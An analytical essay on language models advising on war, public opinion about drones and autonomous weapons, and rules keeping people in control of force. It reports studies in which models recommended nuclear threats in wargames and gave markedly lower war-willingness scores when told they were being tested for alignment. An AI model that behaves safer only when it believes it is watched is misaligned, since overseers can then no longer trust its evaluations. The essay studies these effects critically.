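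Lowering a model's temperature makes it give its most likely answer more often. This helps if the model rarely gives rash advice, but not if its most likely answer is to launch, as it was for GPT-5.2 in Touchent's game. An instruction to consider de-escalation protects a leader only if the person writing the prompt includes it. Somebody who wants a war can leave it out or write the opposite, and a leader who sees only the recommendation will not know.

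### From a game to a real crisis

Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. The launch rates therefore leave out refusals that a person asking directly might have received. Other labels can make models appear less willing to use force. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's score fell.

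Calling the situation a game may make a model more aggressive than it would be in a real crisis, and calling it a test makes it look safer. Nobody knows which description produces behaviour closer to that in a real crisis. The models Chupilkin tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which are newer than those Payne used, so this sensitivity, at least, persists in newer models.

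The models also had to pick from a list. Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their questions with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 19% of their answers on escalation. Most of the alternatives they gave were close to a listed option with conditions attached, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The fixed list therefore distorted the results somewhat, but probably did not reverse them. Payne's game left out more options. Its leaders could make public statements but could not telephone each other, send an envoy or ask a third country to mediate. In October 1973, by contrast, Kissinger cleared up a worrying report about Soviet troops with one call to Dobrynin.

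The scoring in Payne's game is a bigger problem. Territory went to whichever side took the more forceful action, so a model that made a concession lost ground unless its opponent conceded at least as much. In the game between two copies of Claude, the rising power was close to defeat on turn 5. Two turns later it threatened the other side's cities while its opponent threatened only military forces, and it won. Coercion works partly this way, but in a real crisis a concession can also bring a ceasefire, keep an ally or save a city, and the scoring gave no credit for these. Several briefings also told the leader that backing down would be disastrous. The rules may explain the lack of concessions as much as the models do. Payne had no human players under the same rules, which would have been the simplest way to separate the two explanations.

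Real leaders hear such things too. Sazonov told Nicholas II that delay threatened disaster. In 2026 Iran's leaders faced an enemy that had killed their superior and called on Iranians to overthrow them, which is close to the regime survival briefing. A staff officer might type almost the same words into a model during a real war. The experiments are therefore worth taking seriously as evidence of how a frightened or partisan briefing affects a machine's advice, though the 95% figure is still not a sound forecast of how often a machine would use nuclear weapons.

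These games represented the public and the institutions around a leader only as text, if at all. No general refused an order, no parliament voted and no crowd blocked tanks. Some models respond to rules when a prompt mentions them. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which had models play out a dispute over the sovereignty of Greenland, found that framing the issue in terms of norms strongly reduced escalation. But a reminder about norms works only on a decision-maker who gives it weight, whereas the Soviet officers who held back in August 1991 restrained the plotters whether or not the plotters cared about the law.

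This absence matters most if a model decides in the leader's place. If it only advises, a president, a minister and a chain of officers can still reject its worst recommendation. Central Command's admiral could tell Trump that further strikes around Hormuz served no purpose, and Trump could agree. Payne's models had no one to give them such advice. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The more likely danger is a leader who formally decides but whose only information comes from the system.

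### Estimates and political judgment

Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, argues that estimates of success and escalation cannot replace political judgement. Suppose a model estimates that a strike has a 70% chance of stopping an enemy's missile programme and a 10% chance of starting a regional war. Even if both figures were right, a president would still not know whether to strike. He would have to decide how much the programme matters, whose lives he may risk to stop it, and whether his country could live with the result. He would also have to answer for the decision afterwards. Lindsay's distinction between prediction and judgement supports the same conclusion, but Renic's argument would hold even if the data were perfect.

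In Payne's tournament, Claude Sonnet 4 was the best forecaster and won the most games, but it also threatened cities more often than its rivals. Predicting an opponent's actions accurately can make a leader bolder as easily as more careful.

In Chupilkin's experiment, each model rated every combination of five factors: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Under the plain prompt, the chance of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 of the 20 models. When the sentence about human values was added, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12, although the facts were identical. A model's recommendation for or against a war therefore includes a judgment about how to weigh lives against advantages. That judgment depends partly on whoever wrote the prompt, and a leader may mistake it for a calculation.

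The best reply to Renic is that leaders have always relied on estimates, many of them terrible. Bethmann Hollweg expected a "brief storm" in 1914. Kissinger and his colleagues ordered a worldwide alert in 1973 because they had misread Brezhnev. A president who receives a decent estimate and the assumptions behind it can base his judgment on something closer to the truth, and nobody has to treat the estimate as the decision. He can also use a model to produce the case against the course he prefers, which a nervous subordinate may not dare to make.

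The reply is persuasive for a leader who has time, independent advisers and the confidence to disagree. He can have his staff put the question to the model several times, with different wording and from the enemy's side, and examine any differences in the answers. If the model recommends a nuclear threat in two runs out of five, he should hear about all five. The reply is much weaker for a leader who is ill, isolated or dependent on one system. He may be unable to tell a sound estimate from a bad one, or to notice that his staff has framed the question to get the answer it wants. He is also the leader most likely to welcome having a machine decide for him.

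## Experiments on public support and retaliation when machines fight

Real governments have to explain soldiers' deaths to their families and retreats to voters, which the language models in Payne's tournament never had to do. Sending machines instead of soldiers changes both tasks. If no one on their side dies, the public may more easily let a war start or grow, but they may also have less to avenge when the enemy destroys a machine. Political scientists have used survey experiments and wargames to test both ideas.

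### Cheaper wars and cheaper losses

Walsh and Schulzke's *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (2018) sets out the argument that drones weaken leaders' restraint in using force. American support for the wars in Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan fell as casualties rose, so leaders had a political reason to avoid putting troops at risk. A drone's pilot may sit thousands of miles from the target, so an enemy could shoot down every American drone without killing one American.

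Bargaining theory raises a similar worry. In an invented example, two countries dispute territory worth 100 to each of them, the stronger has a 60% chance of winning a war over it, and a war would cost each side 20. The stronger country can expect 60 − 20 = 40 from fighting, so it should accept any deal that gives it more than 40. The weaker can expect 40 − 20 = 20, so it should concede up to 80. Both do better than war if the stronger country gets between 40 and 80. If drones cut the stronger country's cost to 5, it will refuse anything below 55. Deals between 55 and 80 are still better than war for both sides, but negotiators who misjudge each other are more likely to miss this narrower range.

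*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) focuses more on how governments respond after an enemy attack. Governments retaliate partly to prevent the next attack and partly out of anger, and Lin-Greenberg expected both motives to be weaker when only a machine was lost. A government can also keep quiet about a wrecked drone more easily than about a dead or captured pilot. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

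Both arguments can be right, because one is about the decision to use force and the other is about the response to a loss. Lin-Greenberg (2025) argues in *The Remote Revolution* that drones make conflicts more frequent but less likely to escalate.

### Audience costs

Voters may also punish a leader for restraint. Audience costs are the political penalty that a leader pays for making a public threat and then backing down. The political scientist James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain how governments convince each other that they mean what they say. If a president announces that he will answer any attack on American aircraft and then does nothing when one comes, he looks weak or incompetent. The enemy knows this and has more reason to believe the announcement. On this account, the president will carry out the threat if

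penalty for backing down > net cost of carrying it out.

The penalty ties his hands, much as the British public thought an automated launch system would tie Putin's.

Voters would probably penalize a president less for ignoring the loss of a drone than for ignoring the deaths of four airmen. This makes it easier for him to stop escalating, but it also makes his warnings of retaliation less believable, and an enemy who doubts them is more likely to shoot.

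It is uncertain how much audience costs matter in practice. In a 2012 article, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Leaders can also avoid these costs by keeping their threats vague.

### Does a drone make people more willing to attack?

Walsh and Schulzke concluded from a series of survey experiments on Americans, run by the polling company YouGov, that drones had "important but nuanced effects" on support for force. Such research has generally found that people more readily support military action that puts no troops at risk.

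Walsh later helped show that this effect may be exaggerated. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh 2020) pointed out that leaders may choose drones for places where ground troops would be in unusual danger. Respondents who read about a drone strike may therefore infer other things about the conflict besides the pilot's safety. McDonald and Walsh ran three experiments in which the weather determined whether the attack used drones or ground troops, so respondents could infer nothing about the target from the choice. Support for drone attacks and ground attacks no longer differed.

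The result counts against the claim that safety itself makes force popular. Respondents who read about drones could infer that no soldier would be in danger, but they were no more supportive. Drones may still make war easier to start, even if voters are indifferent to them. Lin-Greenberg cites separate research finding that American presidents and national security officials are more willing to send drones than crewed aircraft. A president who expects voters to object less to drones may order a strike he would otherwise have ruled out, even if he is wrong about the voters.

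People also care about deaths on the other side. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults in January 2023 to judge military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Civilian deaths affected support the most, but the type of weapon also mattered. Respondents found cyber attacks the most acceptable, followed in order by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon even if it was deadlier or less effective.

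This restraint depends on what the public learns about the victims. *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield* (Lushenko, 2025) describes two earlier studies in which Lushenko and his colleagues varied details about the targets of American drone strikes, such as skin colour, location and sex. Support was highest among respondents who received no such details. A government may therefore face less opposition if it withholds information about the people it has killed, as the Pentagon has done over the school at Minab.

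### Weapons that choose their own targets

When pollsters ask about fully autonomous weapons without giving context, most people object. Human Rights Watch's *killer robots survey shows opposition remains strong* (2021) reports an Ipsos survey of 28 countries in which 62% of respondents opposed such weapons and 21% supported them. A group that campaigns for a ban commissioned the survey.

Opposition to autonomous weapons weakens when the survey question mentions an advantage. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) reports a 2015 American experiment in which 61% supported autonomous weapons described as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives. Only 41% supported them when they were described as meant for attack and no more effective. Because the two descriptions differed in both purpose and effectiveness, the comparison cannot show which mattered more.

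*Algorithmic Aversion?* tested accuracy separately in an experiment with 999 Americans, who read about a United Nations-mandated operation against insurgents and chose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. Respondents were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but support shifted quickly towards it when it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Assurances that military leaders would take responsibility for civilian deaths had no clear effect.

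In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues surveyed people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China about the accuracy of autonomous weapons. They varied what respondents read about the risk of hitting the wrong target, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries reacted to the risk in similar ways, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall.

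If people judge these weapons by their error rates, whoever supplies those figures, usually a government or a manufacturer, will have considerable influence over public opinion. As Parnas warned about missile defence, nobody can test such systems under realistic conditions before a war.

The largest recent study measured whether people find military AI acceptable, not whether it makes them more willing to fight. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026, the month before the attack on Iran began. The countries were China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three uses involved lethal force and three did not, and the AI's role in each group ranged from giving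 advice to acting alone.

A defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating was below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. The scale runs from 1 to 7, so its midpoint is 4, although the paper gives it as 3.5. The table shows how strongly three attitudes were associated with support, where zero means no association.

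| Attitude | Support for all six uses | Support for the autonomous lethal system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI is dangerous for society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Machines should never decide on life and death | −0.02 | −0.17 |

People who had moral objections to machines that kill were less supportive of the autonomous system, but hardly differed from others in their overall support for the six uses. More hawkish respondents were more supportive of military AI in general. Surprisingly, people who thought AI dangerous were also slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents fear AI because it is powerful and therefore want their own side to have it. Their survey cannot test this explanation because it only compared people who already held different views.

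These results suggest that a government that keeps a person formally in charge of each strike, as Central Command promised in March, will probably meet little public opposition to its other uses of military software.

The public may still punish someone when a machine makes a mistake. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three experiments on a representative sample of Americans that varied how far a weapon acted by itself. Autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the weapon was, but the more autonomous it was, the less they blamed its military operator for civilian deaths. This seems fair to the operator, but it does not show that people instead blame the leader who chose to deploy the weapon. If they do not, leaders can automate a dangerous task with less political risk than if they assigned it to an officer.

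### Seven games about a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg tested his ideas about retaliation on 28 people with military experience, whom he divided at random into seven teams. Each team played a group of American military planners and had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

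| Team's response | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a mission to recover wreckage or remains | 1, "if easy" | 2 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only seven games. If three of the teams would have chosen strikes whichever aircraft they had lost, random assignment would have put exactly those three in the crewed-aircraft group only once in 35 times.

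On one drone team, an army officer joked, "Where do you bury the survivors?", and the team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An army colonel on a crewed-aircraft team said, "The gloves are off." But most of the discussion was practical. The drone teams worried more than Lin-Greenberg had expected about looking weak, and they proposed diplomatic protests, sanctions and shows of force. The teams that had lost a crew tried to limit their strikes. One of them overruled a member who wanted to move forces into position before striking, but decided to hit only one missile site, from inside friendly airspace.

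Lin-Greenberg then gave 158 American officers a similar story and asked them to choose among five responses, from doing nothing to a limited air strike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived and was captured or rescued.

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, and the United States responded with a cyber attack. But losing a crew does not always lead to air strikes. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, killing 31 people. The United States assembled a large force nearby, but Nixon did not order an attack. The players in the games were planners advising a commander, and a president may reject such advice.

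### When losses become routine

The enemy shot down only one aircraft in each game. Lin-Greenberg accepts that repeated attacks on drones could bring a stronger response, especially if a country loses so many that it can no longer carry out its operations. He expects countries with small fleets to reach that point sooner. In another wargame, he found that players were more willing to shoot down a drone when they did not expect retaliation, so restraint that keeps each incident from escalating may also encourage more incidents.

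The total risk depends on both numbers:

expected retaliatory strikes = number of shootdowns × chance that each one brings a strike.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that an enemy shoots down one crewed aircraft a year and there is a 60% chance of a strike in response. If the chance is only 5% for a drone, using drones reduces the risk of a strike as long as the enemy shoots down fewer than 12 a year.

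The chance of retaliation may also change after each loss. One of the four drone teams threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. A government that made that threat in public would lose support at home if it ignored the next loss (an "audience cost"). The same team wanted fighter jets to escort future drones, which would have put pilots back within range of Katunia's missiles.

On the other hand, people get used to losing machines. One player pointed out that Predators had been lost before and called the drone "a mostly disposable asset". A country will probably remain restrained after repeatedly losing cheap drones that it can easily replace, but it is less likely to do so after losing its last few aircraft that can watch an enemy's missile sites.

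Only the side that has lost a machine has this reason for restraint. When Iranian drones set fire to fuel tanks at Kuwait's airport in March 2026, it was no comfort to Kuwaitis that the drones had no pilots aboard. If a drone kills people, their relatives and government have as much to avenge as if a crewed bomber had killed them.

### How opinion reaches a decision

Allison and colleagues cite three experiments in which public opinion influenced officials. Chu and Recchia (2022) found that senior politicians changed their views on international questions after seeing opinion data. Lin-Greenberg (2021) found that public resistance made officers wary of recommending force, and Smetana and colleagues (2025) found that public preferences affected policymakers' willingness to support using nuclear weapons. Opinion can therefore influence the advice a leader receives as well as the decision itself.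 If officers leave out an option because they expect the public to oppose it, the president may never consider it.

According to *What Makes a Weapon Too Horrific to Use?*, from the Irregular Warfare Initiative, leaders who use weapons associated with civilian harm often have to defend them afterwards to sceptical audiences as necessary or exceptional, and criticism can make a policy harder to sustain.

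Public opinion acts too slowly to influence a decision that a crew makes in seconds after a radar warning, except through rules written earlier. If a program fires back automatically, no officer can hold fire out of concern that voters would object. Public opinion can then matter only by influencing the people who write or approve the program's rules, perhaps years before the attack and before most voters have heard of the system.

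A politically weak leader may follow public opinion more closely. Suppose a leader needs 50% support to stay in office, and backing down from a threat would lower his support by five points. He could back down and stay in office with 62% support, but not with 53%. If the public wants peace, the same weakness gives him a reason to seek a ceasefire.

But a weak leader has to satisfy whoever can remove him, and that may not be the public as a whole. Pezeshkian withdrew his apology to Iran's neighbours within hours because hardliners pressured him, and the opinion of ordinary Iranians had no visible effect. In the United States, six in ten voters thought the war with Iran was a mistake, but they could not end it themselves, though they could vote against Trump's party in November.

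Other weakened leaders cannot act on public opinion. If a leader is out of contact or his army will not obey him, crowds demanding peace have to persuade whoever controls the missiles, who may not depend on voters. A leader who relies on his staff for information may mistake a rally they have organised for the national mood. A dead leader's successor may find it easier to abandon a threat he did not make himself, but it may be harder if the dead leader has become a martyr. None of the drone games or weapon surveys varied how secure the leader was in office, so these arguments rest on historical cases and reasoning.

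### Publics whose leaders have been killed

Most of these experiments asked Americans to imagine a war. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) criticizes research on drones for the same focus on Americans, and reports experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany. China was the only autocracy in either the nine-country survey or the four-country experiment. Chinese respondents may have been careful about what they told a pollster, and their government does not have to win elections. Jungherr and colleagues also left out Russia, Israel and Ukraine, where people have much more experience of war with drones. Lushenko and his colleagues have since run an experiment on Israelis as well as Americans, partly to see how the war in Gaza affects such attitudes.

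None of these experiments asked people how they would react if an enemy killed their own head of state. Lin-Greenberg's reasoning suggests that many would want revenge. He argues that attacks that humiliate or outrage people cause more anger, and that anger makes them more willing to take risks. Killing a national leader would probably humiliate and outrage people far more than shooting down a drone. The hardliners who demonstrated in June over "the blood of my Leader" fit this expectation. Even a country that automated its front line and lost no soldiers could therefore face strong demands for revenge if its leader were killed.

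Researchers could test this by describing the same enemy strike to people in several countries and varying whether it destroyed a drone, killed an aircrew or killed the head of state. They could then ask whether respondents would accept a truce signed by an unfamiliar successor.

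## Rules that reserve decisions on force to people in office

Before soldiers can obey a truce order from an unfamiliar successor, they have to know that he is entitled to give it. The United States, China and the United Nations have all produced rules or statements about keeping people in control of weapons, but these do not ensure that a country's lawful leader can order the weapons to stop firing. In an invented case, an air strike kills the American president and cuts every link between Washington and a naval base. The base has an automated air defence that fires at any enemy missile, drone or aircraft within 100 kilometres. The Pentagon approved it before the war, a trained crew supervises it, and it is working as designed. On the second day the enemy offers a truce and the lawful successor accepts, but he cannot contact the base, and enemy aircraft are still patrolling within range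 of its air defence.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Under the updated text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever a weapon applies force. Operators must understand the weapon and be able to see what it is doing and how to switch its functions on and off. The directive does not require them to know whether the war still has a purpose.

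The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires two undersecretaries of defence, who are political appointees, and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most such weapons before formal development. A similar group must approve them again before fielding. Some defensive systems are exempt, including supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons.

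One clause requires a weapon to complete an engagement within a time and area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must break off or request the operator's input before continuing. Its permission to engage therefore expires, provided that somebody has set a time limit.

The directive binds the department's own staff, and the department can rewrite it. In June 2026 Donald Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had no fixed revision cycle before. In July Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. CSIS wants the new definitions to treat software that links sensors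 to weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's 2023 text excludes systems that are not weapons, so it probably does not cover Maven, the targeting software used against Iran.

Another Pentagon document, a targeting doctrine revised in April without an announcement, already anticipates less human involvement. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the doctrine envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That reply describes current practice, so it can be true even if the doctrine is right about future wars.

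Outsiders can check very little of this. The directive requires developers to follow the department's principles for responsible AI. In October the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported on how ten of more than 300 AI projects were following them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said their requirements did not match the guidelines. Three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so these problems may still be fixed. But the office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts, and the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the rest.

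### Nuclear weapons: a policy statement and a summit promise

Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025 is the American statute on AI and nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study of how the United States is modernising its nuclear command system, quotes the section's main provision, which is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including "the principle requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress worded this as a statement of policy, with "should" instead of "shall", so it would be difficult to enforce in court. The human action it protects, such as an officer turning a key, comes after the president has decided.

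Hays describes the president as the sole authority over nuclear weapons and defines the "never" half of the always/never problem as no use without explicit presidential authorisation. Eisenhower and Johnson gave such authorisation in advance, in secret instructions that commanders held for years. If a general launched under such an instruction after the president's death, with officers turning the keys, the launch could satisfy both Hays's definition and section 1638.

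General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that a human would stay in the loop for decisions "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment". His promise is unusual because it covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it. The Biden administration had used similar words in the guidance accompanying its 2024 memorandum on AI and national security. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum "and associated guidance". Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, although the White House also ordered a classified annex.

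Hays covers what a president needs to know in more detail than any of these rules do. American warning depends on "dual phenomenology", meaning reports from at least two independent kinds of sensor, a protection Stanislav Petrov lacked in 1983. The main warning satellites have also been certified through a formal process meant to ensure that they behave exactly as intended, even under attack. The Pentagon is now adding large numbers of cheaper satellites, some of which may contribute to nuclear warning without being certified. Hays asks how a president should weigh their data, and how anyone can guarantee safety once AI combines the feeds. If one model processes the reports from both kinds of sensor, a single fault could make both falsely indicate an attack. Nobody outside the government can check for this, because the certification rules are classified.

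In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement rather than a treaty, so it created no legal duty and no inspections. To check compliance, each country would have to read the other's launch software and standing orders, which no nuclear state would allow, and engineers could change the software the day after an inspection. The statement also did not specify which human must have control, so even the Soviet Perimeter system would have complied if a duty crew decided whether to fire.

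### The United Nations

Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017, under a 1980 treaty on inhumane weapons. They work by consensus, so one objecting state can block a text. The Congressional Research Service notes that international forums have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The experts' drafts call for human judgment and control suited to the circumstances. Like the Pentagon's phrase "appropriate levels", this wording lets each government decide how much is enough. A treaty on these lines would bind the states that joined it, but compliance would be hard to verify. The same missile can often run with or without human approval, and an inspector who saw it in a warehouse could not tell which mode its owner would use in war.

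The General Assembly has also adopted resolutions, including one in late 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command that the United States and Russia voted against. These resolutions express the majority's view and put some political pressure on governments, but they are not binding.

### The Pentagon and its suppliers

In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, quarrelled over contract limits that barred the model's use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. According to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*, a critical commentary on military AI, the Pentagon wanted to use the products it bought for any "lawful purposes". The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and removed its products from national security systems, and the company's efforts to overturn the ban have had mixed results. The Pentagon's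 technology chief says in Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon’s Emil Michael Says* that it was not hard to stop using Claude. The department still uses models from Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company.

NSPM-11 then set a general policy that agencies must ensure no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) interprets this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

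A company can refuse to sell software for a particular use, or keep the power to switch it off once an army relies on it. The case against letting a company keep that power is strong, because voters cannot remove an executive, and an enemy could threaten him or steal his password. In the invented case, a supplier with a remote switch could have stopped the base firing and saved the truce. But an executive would then have shut down a country's air defence on his own judgment, and another might do the same in the middle of an attack.

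Refusing to sell is easier to defend. The Pentagon could buy from other suppliers, so Anthropic's refusal did not decide American policy. It would have come closer if every capable supplier had insisted on the same terms. The Pentagon's best argument is that an elected president and the officials he appoints should decide how the armed forces fight. But limiting use to "lawful purposes" restrains them only as far as the law does, and Congress has left most of this subject open. The officials who want to use the software would also be the first to judge whether a use was lawful.

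Congress may write the requirement for human judgment into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence act that would do this. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would need ways to intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to record how weapons selected targets and keep a register of failures and near misses. The draft would also bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from choosing nuclear targets. The Pentagon's testing office would check that the weapons worked as expected, but the proposed budget for the year would cut its funding by two-thirds.

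Congress had still not agreed on a final act by 17 November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs legislation. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

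### Whose judgment?

None of these rules would stop the naval base from firing on the second day.

| Rule | Whose judgment satisfies it | What happens at the base |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | The commander and crew | Firing continues unless someone had set a time limit |
| Senate draft | An operator who can intervene | The crew can stop the weapon but have no order to |
| UN drafts on autonomous weapons | The weapon's users | Firing continues |
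| Section 1638 | Whoever carries out a president's nuclear order | Does not apply |
| Biden-Xi statement | Anyone who decides on nuclear use | Does not apply |

The crew exercise human judgment throughout. They check that each radar track is an enemy aircraft and that the weapon is behaving normally, and they are right every time. But no rule gives them the decision that matters, which is whether to accept a truce and let those aircraft pass. That decision belongs to the successor. Emil Michael's promise of "appropriate human judgment at every level", quoted in Hindustan Times, would not help either, because the base has lost the level that could end the war.

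Annett proposes moving people closer to or further from individual decisions as the pace and risk of the fighting change. They might approve each act, supervise a machine that acts first, or shape its aims and thresholds. This is more flexible than a fixed rule and could keep a person involved in the decisions most likely to cause escalation. But it only determines a person's role relative to the machine, and the crew's role was already satisfactory.

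The list of definitions in NSPM-11 comes closest to addressing the problem. It defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority for a lawful objective, and NSPM-11 requires the updated directive to respect that chain. The update would cover the invented case if it explained what a weapon should do when its operators lose contact with everyone above them. Under the 2023 text, a weapon can keep following a commander's intentions after the government has changed its mind.

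### Successors and delegations that run out

The first remedy is a clear line of succession, so that the forces know in advance who may give orders after a leader dies. Each successor also needs codes that the forces will accept. Otherwise a base might receive valid-looking orders from two rivals, as could have happened under Johnson in 1964. Publishing the order of offices and keeping their holders' locations secret would remove most of the doubt about who is in command.

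Publishing a list of successors helps an enemy choose targets. Each extra set of codes also gives another person the chance to misuse them, as could have happened in the Soviet Union in August 1991. With a clear line of succession, those at the base would know whom to obey, but the successor would still need a way to contact them.

A government can also make delegated authority expire. Eisenhower's commanders lost theirs once they could reach the president again, but it could have run on indefinitely if they never did. Under a timed delegation, the base would need a coded renewal from the government every day, and its wider permission to fire would lapse without one. The danger is that an enemy could cause the lapse by jamming the radio. If the base's officers expect a renewal every hour, and the enemy blocks each message with probability *b*, then over *n* hours

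chance that every renewal fails = *b*^*n*.

If jamming blocks nine messages in ten, a six-hour limit would lapse by mistake 53% of the time and a 24-hour limit 8%. Real jamming often blocks many messages in a row, so the chance of a mistaken lapse under the 24-hour limit would be higher. A longer limit also keeps a dead government's orders in force for longer.

Delegating authority only for defence avoids some of this. The base could keep permission to shoot at missiles and drones heading towards it, however long the silence lasted, but lose permission to attack anything else. But attack and defence are hard to separate. An aircraft 90 kilometres away may be observing the truce or preparing to fire, and a crew that has to wait for it to fire will have less time to respond.

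### Stopping when contact is lost

A timed delegation stops a force after a set period. A stricter default would make the force cease fire as soon as it lost contact. In the case of the naval base, this would have been enough to protect the truce, but it would also have given the enemy a reason to cut the base's cables before every attack.

The choice depends on four estimates. Stopping saves more lives if

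chance that the government wants to stop × lives lost by firing on > chance that the enemy exploits the pause × lives lost in the pause.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 30% chance that the successor wants a truce, in which case continuing to fire would kill 10,000 people. There is also a 10% chance that the enemy would attack during a pause and kill 20,000. Stopping is better, because it leads to 2,000 expected deaths and continuing leads to 3,000. But once the enemy learns that the base stops firing when the link is broken, it has a reason to break the link. If the chance of an attack during a pause rises to 20%, stopping leads to 4,000 expected deaths, and the base should keep firing. If the base stops attacking aircraft but keeps shooting down incoming weapons, an attack during the pause might kill only 5,000. Expected deaths from stopping would then fall to 1,000,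 even though the enemy knows the rule.

A partial default of this kind looks like the best single change for conventional forces. It would fit in the directive, beside the existing requirement to break off or ask the operator. It would suit ground forces less well, because a unit under artillery attack cannot defend itself for long without shooting back at the guns.

Code locks on nuclear weapons already prevent firing by default when contact is lost. Governments that fear decapitation have deliberately weakened that default, and they are unlikely to restore it unless they have leaders, weapons and radio links that can survive a first strike.

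### Halt orders and the links that carry them

A successor who could transmit orders would not need to rely on a default. Governments could make halt orders easier to give than orders to fire, because a mistaken pause usually does less damage than a mistaken attack. For example, any two of five named officials might be able to halt the forces, while only the president could order a new attack. Officials could then halt the forces even if the president were dead, ill or not responding. But two traitors, or an enemy who had captured their codes, could also disarm the country in the middle of a battle. Forces should therefore keep shooting down incoming weapons after a halt order unless the president or his successor orders them to stop that too.

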